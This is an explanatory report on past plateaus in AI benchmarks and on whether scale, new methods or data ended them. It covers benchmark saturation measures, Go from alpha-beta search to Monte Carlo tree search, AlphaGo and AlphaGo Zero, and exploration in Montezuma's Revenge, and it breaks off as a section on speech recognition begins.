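# Historical plateaus in AI benchmarks and what ended them

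## What a plateau is and how to tell what ended it

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed tasks with fixed scoring rules, such as labelling a set of photographs or proving a set of theorems. Scores on some benchmarks have risen steadily, but on others the best score barely moved for years while people worked to raise it, and then climbed quickly. This happened in Go, speech recognition, protein structure prediction and formal mathematics. The flat period is a plateau if the best score was still well below the maximum.

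When scores on a benchmark stop improving, AI may have reached a real limit on the task, or it may still lack something it needs, perhaps a bigger computer or a new idea. Past plateaus offer evidence about which explanation was right, but only where we can establish why progress stopped and what restarted it.

### Benchmarks and the curve of best scores

Most machine-learning benchmarks split data into a training set and a test set, let model builders do anything they like with the training set, and rank their models on the test set (Hardt, 2025, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*). A metric reduces each model's performance to a single number, such as the percentage of photographs it labels correctly. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji et al., 2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a community of researchers has adopted as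 a shared way to compare methods. Some benchmarks have no test set of the usual kind. A Go program plays against opponents, and a theorem-proving program submits its proofs to a verifier, a program that automatically checks whether an answer is correct.

The state of the art is the best score reported up to a given date. Plotted against time, it never goes down, because a worse result leaves the old record standing. If the best new systems of four successive years score 61, 60, 64 and 63, the curve shows 61, 61, 64 and 64. A flat stretch therefore looks the same whether many attempts failed to beat the record or nobody tried.

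Four technical terms recur in the history of these tasks. In *search*, a program looks through possible states of a problem, such as the positions that can follow from a move in a board game, for one with the property it needs. There are usually far too many states to store or visit, so the order in which the program tries them matters a great deal. A *neural network* is a model made of layers of connected nodes. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, when the model makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). *Pretraining* is the first and most expensive stage in building a general-purpose model, during which the network learns patterns from large amounts of text, images or other data. *Reinforcement learning* improves a model by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. It is simplest when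 a computer can decide which outputs to reward, for example by scoring a finished game or verifying a proof.

### Why a curve goes flat

The broadest survey of benchmark curves comes from Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*. They give three possible causes for a long halt in the state of the art:

- technological stagnation, in which nobody has the technical means to do better;
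- stagnation of research intensity, in which people have lost interest in the benchmark;
- saturation, in which scores have reached the benchmark's ceiling and cannot go higher.

In this report, a benchmark has plateaued only if its scores stopped rising because the technology stagnated. Scores can also stop rising because researchers abandoned the benchmark for other work, or because it is saturated, meaning that they succeeded at the task or at least that the test can no longer measure improvement.

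Ott and colleagues collected data on 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Only about half had results from three or more points in time. They kept score trajectories with at least five entries spanning at least one year, which left 1,079 trajectories from 654 benchmarks (a benchmark with several metrics can contribute several trajectories). They used a type of neural network to sort these by shape. The largest group, with 460 trajectories, resembled continuous growth. Another 378 rose early and then flattened. The remaining 241, or 22%, stayed flat or nearly flat and then jumped.

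So a stall followed by a jump is a common pattern. But not all 241 cases should be counted as plateaus, because a trajectory had to span only one year to qualify, and the flat stretch before a jump could last only months. The curves also don't show the true ceiling of each test. Ott and colleagues rescaled every trajectory to run from its own lowest value to its highest, because nobody has worked out realistic ceilings for thousands of benchmarks. As a result, a benchmark stuck at 30% correct can have exactly the same shape as one stuck at 99%. The group of 378 therefore mixes all three causes of flatness.

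The source data also have gaps. The scores came from Papers With Code, a public repository of benchmark results. Ott and colleagues read a random sample of 365 papers that cited 20 of the datasets, and estimated that the repository held about a third of all state-of-the-art results. With so many results missing, some gradual improvements will look like a plateau followed by a sudden jump. Papers With Code shut down in July 2025, according to the course provider Coursera, so researchers can't simply extend the count with newer results from it, although its data remain public.

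A more recent measure of flatness runs into the same difficulty about ceilings. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the five best models on each of 60 language benchmarks could still be told apart, rather than following the record over time. It calls a benchmark stagnated if the top models are statistically indistinguishable, and saturated if their scores are also close to the ceiling. Its saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. An index near 1 means that the gap is small compared with the noise. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, defined as an index of at least 0.7.

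However, the formula does not include the distance to the ceiling, because Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score in place of the ceiling. They treat the effective size of a test as the square root of its number of questions. On a test of 10,000 questions, the formula gives 0.82 when the best and fifth-best models score 90% and 88%, and 0.91 when they score 30% and 28%. The test on which every model fails most of the questions therefore comes out as more saturated. Akhtar and colleagues note that clustering at a low level reflects stagnation, which new kinds of model may end, and they leave separating real saturation from temporary plateaus to future work.

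No formula yet identifies a plateau. Someone has to examine each benchmark, estimate what score a perfect system could get (often less than 100%, since test sets contain wrong labels), and check that capable people were still trying to improve on it. Even then, the scoring can mislead, because a pass mark can hide gradual improvement and a weak baseline can make a jump look larger than it was.

### Scale, method and data

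When a plateau ends, the usual candidates for credit are scale, method and data.

*Scale* means a larger model, more training compute or more compute per problem, with the method unchanged. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. Test-time compute is the number used while the system works on a problem. A game-playing system, for instance, uses more of it when it examines more positions before choosing a move. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes most of the past decade's advances to larger training runs, and more recent gains to models that process a problem for longer and write out intermediate steps.

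*Method* means the algorithm, the architecture (how the parts of a neural network are connected) or the training procedure, as distinct from the resources that go into it. *Data* means the examples a system learns from, whether people collect them from the world or a program or model generates them (synthetic data).

The three causes can overlap. For example, a program that learns by playing millions of games against itself uses a method that turns compute into data. Distinguishing the causes is still useful, because a larger budget would have ended a plateau sooner if scale was what ended it, but might have achieved nothing if a new method did.

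### The two-by-two test

Successful systems usually change several things at once, so the historical record alone is rarely enough to tell which change mattered. The direct way to find out is to run the old method with the new resources and the new method with the old resources. Together with the two historical results, these complete a two-by-two table of methods and resources.

Suppose that a benchmark contains 100 problems. The best system has solved 40 of them for years. Then a team introduces a new method, uses a hundred times as much compute, and solves 70. Here are three invented sets of results that fit this history, with each two-by-two table written out as a single line:

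| | Old method, old compute | Old method, new compute | New method, old compute | New method, new compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute is enough | 40 | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| The gains add up | 40 | 55 | 55 | 70 |
| Each needs the other | 40 | 40 | 40 | 70 |

The first and last columns show the same published scores in every row, 40 before and 70 after, so someone who knows only those scores cannot tell the situations apart. The situations differ only in the two middle columns, which give the results of experiments that nobody needed to run to set the record.

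In the bottom row of the table, more compute or the new method alone gains nothing, but the two together gain 30 problems. This makes the credit hard to divide, because the whole gain appears when the second of the two is added, whichever one that is. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) faced the same problem when they divided up the progress in image classification in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. They averaged each factor's contribution over every possible order, a technique known as the Shapley value. Here, that assigns 15 problems to compute and 15 to the method.

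An equal split credits each change with 15 points, whether the gains add up or each change needs the other. But a laboratory with money and no new idea would have reached 55 in the first case and stayed at 40 in the second. The split hides this difference, which would have mattered most to people during the plateau. When each change needs the other, every experiment that makes only one of them fails, and researchers may reasonably conclude that they have reached a limit.

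The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the general argument, about genes and environment, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974). He writes that if two men lay bricks, one can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. In the same way, the right description of the bottom line is that both changes were necessary, and giving each a percentage would add nothing.

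Shares of credit can still summarise a long run of gradual improvement. Erdil and Besiroglu credit algorithms with about 65% of the improvement between two early image-recognition networks, AlexNet and ResNet50, but only about 25% between two later ones, ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) uses the same averaging for language models and finds weak support for the view that compute has mattered more than algorithms since 2014. Both sets of figures come from statistical models fitted to past results, not from rerunning the old systems. The image figures are also a poor guide to what ends a stall, because they describe a field that was mostly improving. Ott and colleagues use ImageNet, the best-known image-classification benchmark, as their example of continuous growth.

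Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, came much closer to running the test. They trained small language models of various sizes using either the LSTM, a neural network from before 2017, or the transformer, the architecture behind most current models. They then compared how much compute each needed to reach the same error. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer at a lenient error threshold and 29 times as much at a stricter one. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2017 gave a gap of about 77 times. The transformer's advantage thus grew with compute, and a comparison at small scale would have made it look like a much smaller advance than it became.

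Gundlach and colleagues also found interactions in the opposite direction. When they measured a series of improvements one at a time and multiplied the gains, the result was a factor of 21.7. A model with all the improvements together gained only a factor of 7.9, presumably because some of them had overlapping effects. Such interactions complicate the most common kind of evidence in AI papers, the ablation, in which researchers remove one component of a system and measure how much performance drops. Ablations are easy to run and often informative, but the separate drops need not add up to the components' combined effect.

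A fair rerun must also use settings that suit the old method. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each type of model. They also turned off dropout in the LSTM, which materially improved the LSTM's results. Dropout helps prevent a model from memorising a small dataset, and it was unnecessary with so much training text. If they had kept the old settings, part of the transformer's measured advantage would have come from the LSTM's poor settings.

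Complete tables are rare. Old systems are expensive to run at modern scale, few researchers keep improving a method the field has dropped, and some old methods cannot use the new resources. Adding data as a third ingredient also increases the table from four cells to eight. For most historical cases, the available evidence is an ablation or two, an old system that someone later ran on better hardware, and the judgement of the people involved, which deserves less weight than the other two.

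### Which plateaus have usable records

Few benchmarks are suited to this analysis, which needs a public record of scores, a flat stretch during which people kept trying, a later rise, and at least some experiments that separate the effects of different ingredients. Go, the video game Montezuma's Revenge, speech recognition, object detection, protein structure prediction, the Winograd sentences (which test common sense through ambiguous pronouns), the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI and formal mathematics meet these conditions, though some fit much better than others. It makes sense to group them by what held back progress, since tasks as different as speech recognition and object detection can share an obstacle.

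This report includes only plateaus after which progress resumed, so its cases can reveal a good deal about how stalls end but not how often they do. The sample probably also leans towards dramatic endings with a famous system attached, since those are the ones people write about and run experiments on.

Ott and colleagues counted 241 curves that jumped and 378 that had flattened, but the share that jumped, about 39%, is not a reliable estimate of how often stalls end. The 378 include saturated benchmarks, which had no room left to rise, and abandoned ones, where nobody was trying to improve the score. The 241 include short pauses that few people would call a plateau. Some curves that were still flat when the data ended, in 2022 at the latest, may have jumped since.

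## Go and Montezuma's Revenge: games where search had no guide

Go is a board game for two players, and Montezuma's Revenge is a video game in which an explorer climbs through a maze of rooms. AI stalled on both for a similar reason. Programs could try enormous numbers of move sequences but had no good way to tell which were worth pursuing. Progress on Go stalled twice. The researchers who ended the second stall published unusually detailed ablations, so Go is one of the few cases where we can nearly fill in a two-by-two table.

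### Why chess methods failed in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory. For decades, the standard way to program a game like this was to look several moves ahead, score each resulting position with a formula called an evaluation function, and work backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. Alpha-beta search gets the same answer with less computation by skipping moves that cannot affect it. Suppose the program has found that Black's move A leads to a score of at least +3. It then examines move B and finds a White reply that brings the score down to −2. It can stop examining B, because B is worse than A whatever White's other replies lead to.

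If every position offers *b* moves, looking *d* moves ahead means examining about *b*^*d* positions. Alpha-beta search cuts this to about *b*^(*d*/2) at best, so each extra move of depth multiplies the work by the square root of *b*. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts the number of legal moves per position at about 35 in chess and 250 in Go. An extra move of depth therefore multiplies the work by about 6 in chess and 16 in Go.

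Chess programs could keep searching deeper because computers kept getting faster. Their evaluation functions were also good enough for the extra depth to produce better moves. Even a count of the pieces, with a queen worth about nine pawns, is a good indication of who is winning. Chess programs therefore improved steadily, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

The larger number of moves in Go does not explain why the same approach failed there. If computers double in speed every two years, a chess program can look one move further ahead about every five years and a Go program about every eight, so the extra moves would slow progress but not stop it. The small 9×9 board that beginners use provides better evidence. Coulom (2006) pointed out in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that 9×9 Go has fewer legal positions than chess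 and a similar number of moves per position. Chess methods still could not produce a 9×9 program that beat experienced humans.

The main obstacle was evaluation, because looking further ahead is of little use if the program misjudges the positions it finds there. A stone placed early can decide a fight hundreds of moves later, and a player with less territory often has a better strategic position to make up for it. Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues (2012), in *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, judged that the best known formulas evaluated positions at the level of a beginner. Chess programs can wait for a quiet position, with no captures pending, before they apply the formula. Coulom noted that waiting helps much less in Go, because most positions are still very unsettled even when no capture is available.

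By 2002, three decades of work on computer Go had produced more than a dozen doctoral theses and over 50 programs, according to the ICGA Journal, which covers computer games. Amateur Go ranks run from about 30 kyu (a beginner) up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan up to 7 dan. The difference between two players' ranks is the number of extra stones, or handicap, that the weaker one needs for an even game. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* puts a 1973 program, probably the first to use alpha-beta search, at about 20 to 25 kyu. Just before the methods changed in 2006, the strongest programs were ranked 6 kyu on KGS, a popular Go server. They had improved by roughly one rank every two years but were still far below expert play.

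Even a 6 kyu rating was too high. Martin Müller, the computer scientist who surveyed the field in *Computer Go* (2002), is a 6 dan amateur. In 1998 he gave The Many Faces of Go, one of the strongest programs in the world, a handicap of 29 stones and won by six points, as he recounts in *Two Representative Computer Go Games*. A fair handicap for a 6 kyu player would have been 11 stones. Most of the program's moves were reasonable, but it fought a stronger opponent as if the game were even instead of protecting its huge lead. In the same year, a 5 kyu amateur gave the commercial version of another leading program 20 stones and won. He had played it many times to find its weaknesses, according to computer-go.info, a site that collects results of games between humans and programs.

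### Monte Carlo tree search

The first plateau ended when programmers stopped trying to write an evaluation formula. A program can instead estimate who is winning by playing the game out to the end many times with random moves and counting the wins. Each of these random continuations is called a rollout. This works in Go because the winner is easy to determine once the game is over, even though mid-game positions are hard to judge.

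Rollouts alone were not enough. Bernd Brügmann tried them in *Monte Carlo Go* in 1993, and his program reached only about 25 kyu on the 9×9 board, though it knew nothing about Go except the rules. One problem is that averaging over random replies makes a move look good if most replies lose, even when a single obvious reply refutes it. In 2006 Coulom combined rollouts with a growing tree of positions, so that the simulated players would gradually find the refutations. The method became known as Monte Carlo tree search. It repeats four steps, which Gelly and colleagues describe as follows:

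1. *Descent.* From the current position, the program moves down through the positions stored in its tree, choosing the highest-scoring move at each one.
2. *Rollout.* When it leaves the tree, it finishes the game with quick, partly random moves for both sides.
3. *Update.* It adds the result to the win and visit counts of every stored position it passed through.
4. *Growth.* It adds the first new position from the rollout to the tree.

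After thousands of repetitions, the tree is deeper along good moves than bad ones. The program then plays a move that did well, usually the one it visited most.

The descent step needs a rule for choosing between a move that has done well so far and one that it has hardly tried. Coulom used a formula that he had tuned by experiment. In the same year, Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, proposed a rule with a mathematical guarantee, called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees). They borrowed it from the problem of a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown odds and must divide his plays between testing the machines and using the best one so far. In its simplest form, the score of a move is

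*w*/*n* + *c* × √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *n* is the number of simulated games that tried the move, *w* is how many of them it won, *N* is the number of simulated games that passed through the position, and *c* is a constant that the programmer sets. The first term is the move's average result. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the program tries the move more often.

Suppose that 100 simulated games have passed through a position with three legal moves, and that *c* is 1. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, which gives these scores:

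| Move | Wins / games | Average | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 / 60 | 0.60 | √(4.6/60) = 0.28 | 0.88 |
| B | 15 / 30 | 0.50 | √(4.6/30) = 0.39 | 0.89 |
| C | 4 / 10 | 0.40 | √(4.6/10) = 0.68 | 1.08 |

The program tries C next, although C has the worst record, because ten games are too few to rule it out. If C then loses four games in a row, its score falls to 0.86 and the program switches to B.

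Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT's chance of choosing a wrong move at the root of the tree falls to zero as the number of simulated games grows. They also compared UCT with plain rollouts on artificial game trees. UCT's error rate kept falling, at about the same pace as that of alpha-beta search, while the error rate of plain rollouts levelled off well above zero. More computing power alone would therefore not have eliminated the errors of plain rollouts, at least on those trees.

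But the new method did need computing power. Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, won a 9×9 tournament in 2006, though he thought luck was probably a main reason. In longer matches against GNU Go, a traditional program that used about 22 seconds per game, Crazy Stone won 25% of games when it had four minutes per game and 36% when it had sixteen. The new method would soon transform the field, but here it lost most games even with far more time. Coulom doubted that searching the whole board this way was reasonable on the full 19×19 grid.

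By early 2011 Zen, the best tree-search program on the KGS Go server, had reached 4 dan on the full board, nine ranks above the 2006 level of 6 kyu. The Many Faces of Go, which had been stuck at the old level, climbed several ranks after switching to tree search. In 2008 a program called MoGo beat an 8 dan professional with a nine-stone handicap, and in 2010 Zen beat a 4 dan professional with a six-stone handicap.

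One of the most important refinements behind this rise let a program share information between positions, on the assumption that a good move in one position is often good in similar ones. Gelly and colleagues, who included some of MoGo's developers, reported that with this refinement the best setting of *c* in MoGo was zero. The bonus that gives UCT its guarantee had become unnecessary in practice, but the combination of rollouts with a growing tree lasted.

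Hardware deserves some of the credit along with the tree, because processors got faster in the thirteen years between Brügmann's program and Coulom's. MoGo also ran on up to 800 processor cores of a supercomputer. However, the traditional programs of 2006 had the same fast processors available as Coulom's and remained at 6 kyu. The new method therefore seems to have been necessary, and it probably needed roughly the hardware of its time to work.

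### The second plateau and networks that predict moves

Progress then slowed. By 2015 the best programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, were ranked 6 dan on KGS, only two ranks above Zen's level in early 2011. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013) described programs as still far weaker than the best humans. This second plateau was short and not completely flat. As in the first, programs were limited by how well they could judge positions, because rollouts are often inaccurate. A rollout continues the game with weak, random moves, and may miss the one sequence that keeps a large group of stones alive.

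Strong human players can recognise promising moves at a glance. In 2014 two groups tried to capture this ability with convolutional neural networks, which already recognised objects in photographs well. A Go board resembles a small image, and online servers had recorded huge numbers of games between experts that the networks could learn from.

In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014), Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey trained an eight-layer network to predict where an expert would play next. It was right 44% of the time. Playing its top prediction without any search, it won almost 90% of 200 games against GNU Go but just over 10% against Fuego, a tree-search program, according to the American Go E-Journal. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), Maddison, Huang and colleagues used twelve layers and predicted 55% of expert moves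 correctly, about the accuracy of a 6 dan human. Their network won 97% of games against GNU Go and matched a tree search that examined two million positions per move.

Two million positions is only about ten thousand simulated games. Maddison and colleagues' network won 11% of its games against Pachi, a tree-search program that ran 100,000 simulated games per move. Neither network ended the plateau alone, but both had learned to judge moves well without looking ahead, an ability tree search lacked.

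Researchers had trained convolutional networks to evaluate Go positions since the 1990s, but had reached only weak kyu level on small boards. By 2014 they had larger networks, graphics processors (GPUs) to train them on, and many more games to learn from, and the second break depended on this added scale and data.

### How AlphaGo worked

AlphaGo, built by the London company DeepMind, put such networks inside a Monte Carlo tree search. Silver and colleagues trained it in stages.

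DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's *policy network*, which assigns a probability to each legal move, on about 30 million positions from expert games. It predicted 57% of expert moves. DeepMind then had a copy of the network play earlier versions of itself and adjusted it to win more often. This second version beat the first in more than 80% of games and, without using any search, beat the Go program Pachi in 85%.

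Next, Silver and colleagues built a *value network*, which predicts the winner from a given position. This is the evaluation function that Go programmers had been unable to write by hand. When they trained it on the recorded human games, it memorised them. Its error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. The positions within a game are nearly identical and share a single result, so even a very large collection contains few independent examples. They solved this with synthetic data, having the policy network play 30 million games against itself and taking one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on test positions.

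During a game, the policy network reduces the number of moves AlphaGo has to search, and the value network reduces how far ahead it has to search. The descent rule resembles UCT, but gives a larger bonus to moves that the policy network rates as more probable. When the search reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo averages the value network's prediction with the result of a fast rollout. The policy network trained to imitate humans worked better inside the search than the stronger version trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suspect this is because humans consider a more varied set of good moves.

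In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in all five games of a formal match, a result many had expected to take another decade. Fan won two of five informal games played with less time per move. In March 2016 an improved version defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

### Method, data and hardware in AlphaGo

Silver and colleagues measured what each component of AlphaGo added by playing versions of it against each other and against other programs. They reported the results as Elo ratings. A 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games and corresponds to roughly one amateur rank. The programs Crazy Stone and Zen rated 1929 and 1888, and the professional player Fan Hui rated 2908.

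All four versions below use tree search and rollouts on one machine, with five seconds per move. They differ only in which networks they have:

| | No value network | Value network |
|---|---|---|
| No policy network | 1457 | 2077 |
| Policy network | 2416 | 2890 |

The policy network alone adds 959 points and the value network alone adds 620. Together they add 1,433, slightly less than the sum of their separate gains. With the policy network but no value network, the program was about two ranks stronger than Crazy Stone and won 53% of their games when it gave Crazy Stone a four-stone handicap.

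However, the version in the top left cell, rated 1457, is far weaker than Crazy Stone because AlphaGo's rollouts contained less hand-coded knowledge of Go, so it is a poor stand-in for the older programs. The full single-machine program rated 961 points above Crazy Stone, and its lead over its own stripped-down version was about 50% larger.

Search also mattered. The policy network rated only 1517 when it played its top choice without search. The program rated 2177 with search and both networks but no rollouts.

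Silver and colleagues also varied the hardware. AlphaGo rated 2181 with one GPU and 2738 with two, but returns fell quickly beyond that. The standard single machine, with 48 processors and 8 GPUs, rated 2890. A version spread over many machines used more than twenty times the hardware, with 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs, and rated 3140, only 250 points higher. It won 77% of its games against the single-machine version.

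These figures make it unlikely that the hardware used during play ended the plateau. AlphaGo with a single GPU and two seconds per move was already stronger than Crazy Stone with 32 processors and five seconds. The single-machine version, rated 2890, was about as strong as Fan Hui. The table does not include an older program running on AlphaGo's many machines. Such a program would probably have gained little, since parallel tree search becomes less efficient as it spreads out. Simulated games that run at the same time cannot use one another's results.

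The ratings by hardware don't include the computation used for training. On 50 GPUs, the first policy network took about three weeks to train, self-play took a day, and the value network took another week. A team with the same ideas in 2006 could not have trained these networks.

On one machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 even games against other programs, a win rate too close to 100% to measure how much stronger it was. Silver and colleagues therefore gave the opponents four handicap stones, and AlphaGo still won 77% of the games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. The improvement was several ranks, whereas programs had previously taken over four years to gain two.

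### AlphaGo Zero and the value of human games

AlphaGo started from records of human games on Go servers. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) tested whether those records were essential by leaving them out.

AlphaGo Zero began with random play and was given only the rules. A single network predicted both good moves and the winner. For each move of each practice game, the program ran a tree search guided by the network, without rollouts, and the search usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search favored and the game's winner. The improved network made the next searches stronger, which produced better games to learn from.

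After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days it beat that version by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's specialised AI chips against its opponent's 48.

For comparison, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a second network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture on human games. It predicted human professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but the self-taught program surpassed it in playing strength within a day. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, later won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm with human games and some hand-designed inputs. Human games were therefore unnecessary, although they had given AlphaGo a faster start.

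Architecture accounted for another large part of the improvement. The researchers trained four networks on the same fixed set of games, so that only the design differed. Using residual connections, which make very deep networks easier to train, added more than 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more.

AlphaGo Zero used large amounts of computing in place of human data. In its three-day run, it played 4.9 million games against itself, at about 0.4 seconds per move. If a game lasts 200 moves, that is about 12 years of play. The team fitted this into three days by running many games at once.

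Search was still useful once the network was strong. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero was rated 5185 with search and 3055 without it. Looking ahead therefore added over 2,000 points to a network that already judged positions extremely well, whereas it had added little to alpha-beta programs with poor evaluation functions.

### Montezuma's Revenge and the missing reward

Self-play in Go always gives a program something to learn from, because even two random players finish the game and one of them wins. A beginner at Montezuma's Revenge scores no points, so it has no such feedback.

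Montezuma's Revenge is a game for the Atari 2600, a home console whose games became a standard test for reinforcement learning. The program, or agent, sees the screen, chooses joystick actions and receives a reward whenever the score rises. In 2015 DeepMind's DQN (deep Q-network) learned to play dozens of Atari games, many at a human level. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), it scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames, which is more than five weeks of continuous play at 60 frames per second.

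DQN explored by occasionally taking a random action instead of the one it rated highest. This works in games where random actions sometimes score points. In Montezuma's Revenge, the first reward is a key. To reach it, the player must climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump over an enemy and climb a third ladder. Many mistakes on the way are fatal. As a hypothetical example, if the route needed 20 correct choices in a row and a random choice were right one time in four, the chance of success would be about one in a trillion per attempt. Until the agent reaches the key once, it has no reward to show it which actions are better.

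More compute could in principle solve the problem by brute force, but each further reward requires another long sequence of actions. Researchers looked for a substitute signal of progress that the agent could use before it had scored any points.

#### Rewarding novelty

In 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues at DeepMind gave the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The simplest version counts how often the agent has seen each screen and gives a bonus inversely proportional to the square root of that count. But exact screens almost never repeat, because an enemy or a platform will have moved slightly, so nearly every count would be zero or one.

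"Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation" replaced the exact count of how often an agent had seen a screen with an estimate from a model that assigns a probability to each screen. If the model gives a screen probability *p* before training on it and *p*′ afterwards, the estimated count is *p*(1 − *p*′)/(*p*′ − *p*). This comes from treating *p* as *n*/*N* and *p*′ as (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 1), then solving for *n*. If one more sighting doubles the probability from 1% to 2%, the estimated count is about one. If it raises the probability only to 1.1%, the count is about ten. Screens that resemble familiar ones already have a high probability, so they count as partly seen.

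DQN with this bonus scored in the thousands and visited far more of the first level's 24 rooms than DQN without it. The learning algorithm was essentially the same, so this is good evidence that the plateau came from poor exploration. The plateau lasted only about a year, from DQN's score of zero to the first real progress, although finishing the level took longer.

In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced random network distillation, a simpler way to measure novelty. They trained one neural network to predict the output of another, whose random weights never changed, on the screens that the agent had visited. The predictions were accurate on familiar screens and poor on new ones, so the error could serve as the bonus. The agent beat the average human score and sometimes completed the first level. It also trained for much longer than DQN had, so scale may explain part of the improvement.

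#### Returning before exploring

An agent guided by novelty bonuses can fail to return to places it hasn't finished exploring. Suppose it finds two corridors and starts down the first. By the time it reaches a dead end, it has used up the bonuses near the entrance, so nothing draws it back to the second corridor. Even if something did, an agent that keeps taking random actions would often die on the way there.

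Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues designed *Go-Explore* (2019) to address this problem. The program keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, with a route to each. It picks a situation, returns to it without exploring on the way, and then takes random actions. If it finds a new situation, or a better route to an old one, it updates the archive. A second phase uses the best routes as demonstrations to train a neural network that can cope with variations in how the game unfolds.

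Go-Explore scored a mean of 43,763 on Montezuma's Revenge. When its archive sorted situations using simple knowledge of the game, such as which room the character was in, the mean rose about fifteenfold to 666,474. The best run scored over 18 million, compared with the human world record of 1.2 million. The gap between the two means suggests that, once the agent could reliably return to earlier situations, the next obstacle was deciding which situations counted as different.

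Go-Explore could return to a point it had already reached in the game by reloading a saved state, whereas earlier agents had to start from the beginning every time. Critics reasonably objected that this may have made the problem easier, since a robot in the physical world cannot reload a saved state.

Ecoffet and colleagues had two answers. The first was that their agent reloaded saved states only in the first phase. The final network played without saved states and with randomness added to the game, and the scores come from that test. This supports the method as a way to produce a good player, but it doesn't make the scores a fair comparison of how well different agents explore.

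*First return, then explore* (2020) describes the other answer, a new version that trains a network to travel back to a chosen situation by playing, without ever reloading the game. This version often reached the treasure room at the end of a level. It learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room entrance more quickly, so it frequently arrived with no lives left. In that case, a bug in the test software blocks progress to the next level, so the researchers had to end each attempt at the first death. The result answers most of the objection because it shows that returning first works without saved states.

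The hardware for all this was modest. Each run of the original exploration phase used one machine with 44 processors, and the version without reloading used 16 smaller machines with a GPU each. Better exploration was clearly the main reason this plateau ended. Go-Explore's random actions were no better chosen than DQN's, but they started from places where a short lucky sequence could be enough to make progress.

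NetHack, a text-based dungeon game with long quests and many ways to die, is a harder version of the same problem, and researchers were still using it to test agents in 2026. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) measures an agent's progress by comparing its dungeon depth and experience level with records of human games, because raw scores can be misleading. An agent may also need to go back up or explore a side branch to make progress. *PRO-LONG* (2026) found that an agent built on a language model played significantly better when it could consult a log of its earlier play.

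## Speech recognition and object detection: hand-designed features

Progress in transcribing telephone calls and in finding objects in photographs stalled for a similar reason. In both fields, researchers worked out by hand which measurements, or *features*, to take from the raw sound or pixels. A learning algorithm that received only these features could learn from examples how much weight to give each one, but it could not recover information that the features left out.

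The plateaus in speech recognition and object detection both ended when deep neural networks, which have many layers, began to learn features instead of relying on hand-designed ones. These networks also used more data and faster hardware, so it is not obvious how much of the improvement came from learning features. But researchers in both fields also tried the old methods with far more data, which fills one of the missing cells in the two-by-two table.

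### How speech recognition worked before deep networks

The usual measure of a transcript is its word error rate. An evaluator lines the transcript up with a correct reference and counts the words that the program replaced, left out or added. NIST's *ASR Metrics*, from the US standards agency, gives the formula:

(substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

Suppose someone says "we went to the lake on Sunday" and the program writes "we want to lake on a Sunday". The program replaced one word, dropped one and added one. The speaker said seven words, so the error rate is 3/7, or 43%.

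Telephone conversations were among the hardest speech to recognize, because people hesitate, correct themselves and talk over each other. The best-known benchmark uses Switchboard, a collection of calls from the 1990s in which pairs of strangers discuss an assigned topic.

Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, describe the design that almost all systems shared. It had four parts:

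1. *Features.* The program cut the recording into short overlapping slices, called frames, and reduced each to a few dozen numbers. Engineers had chosen these to keep what distinguishes one speech sound from another and discard the rest.
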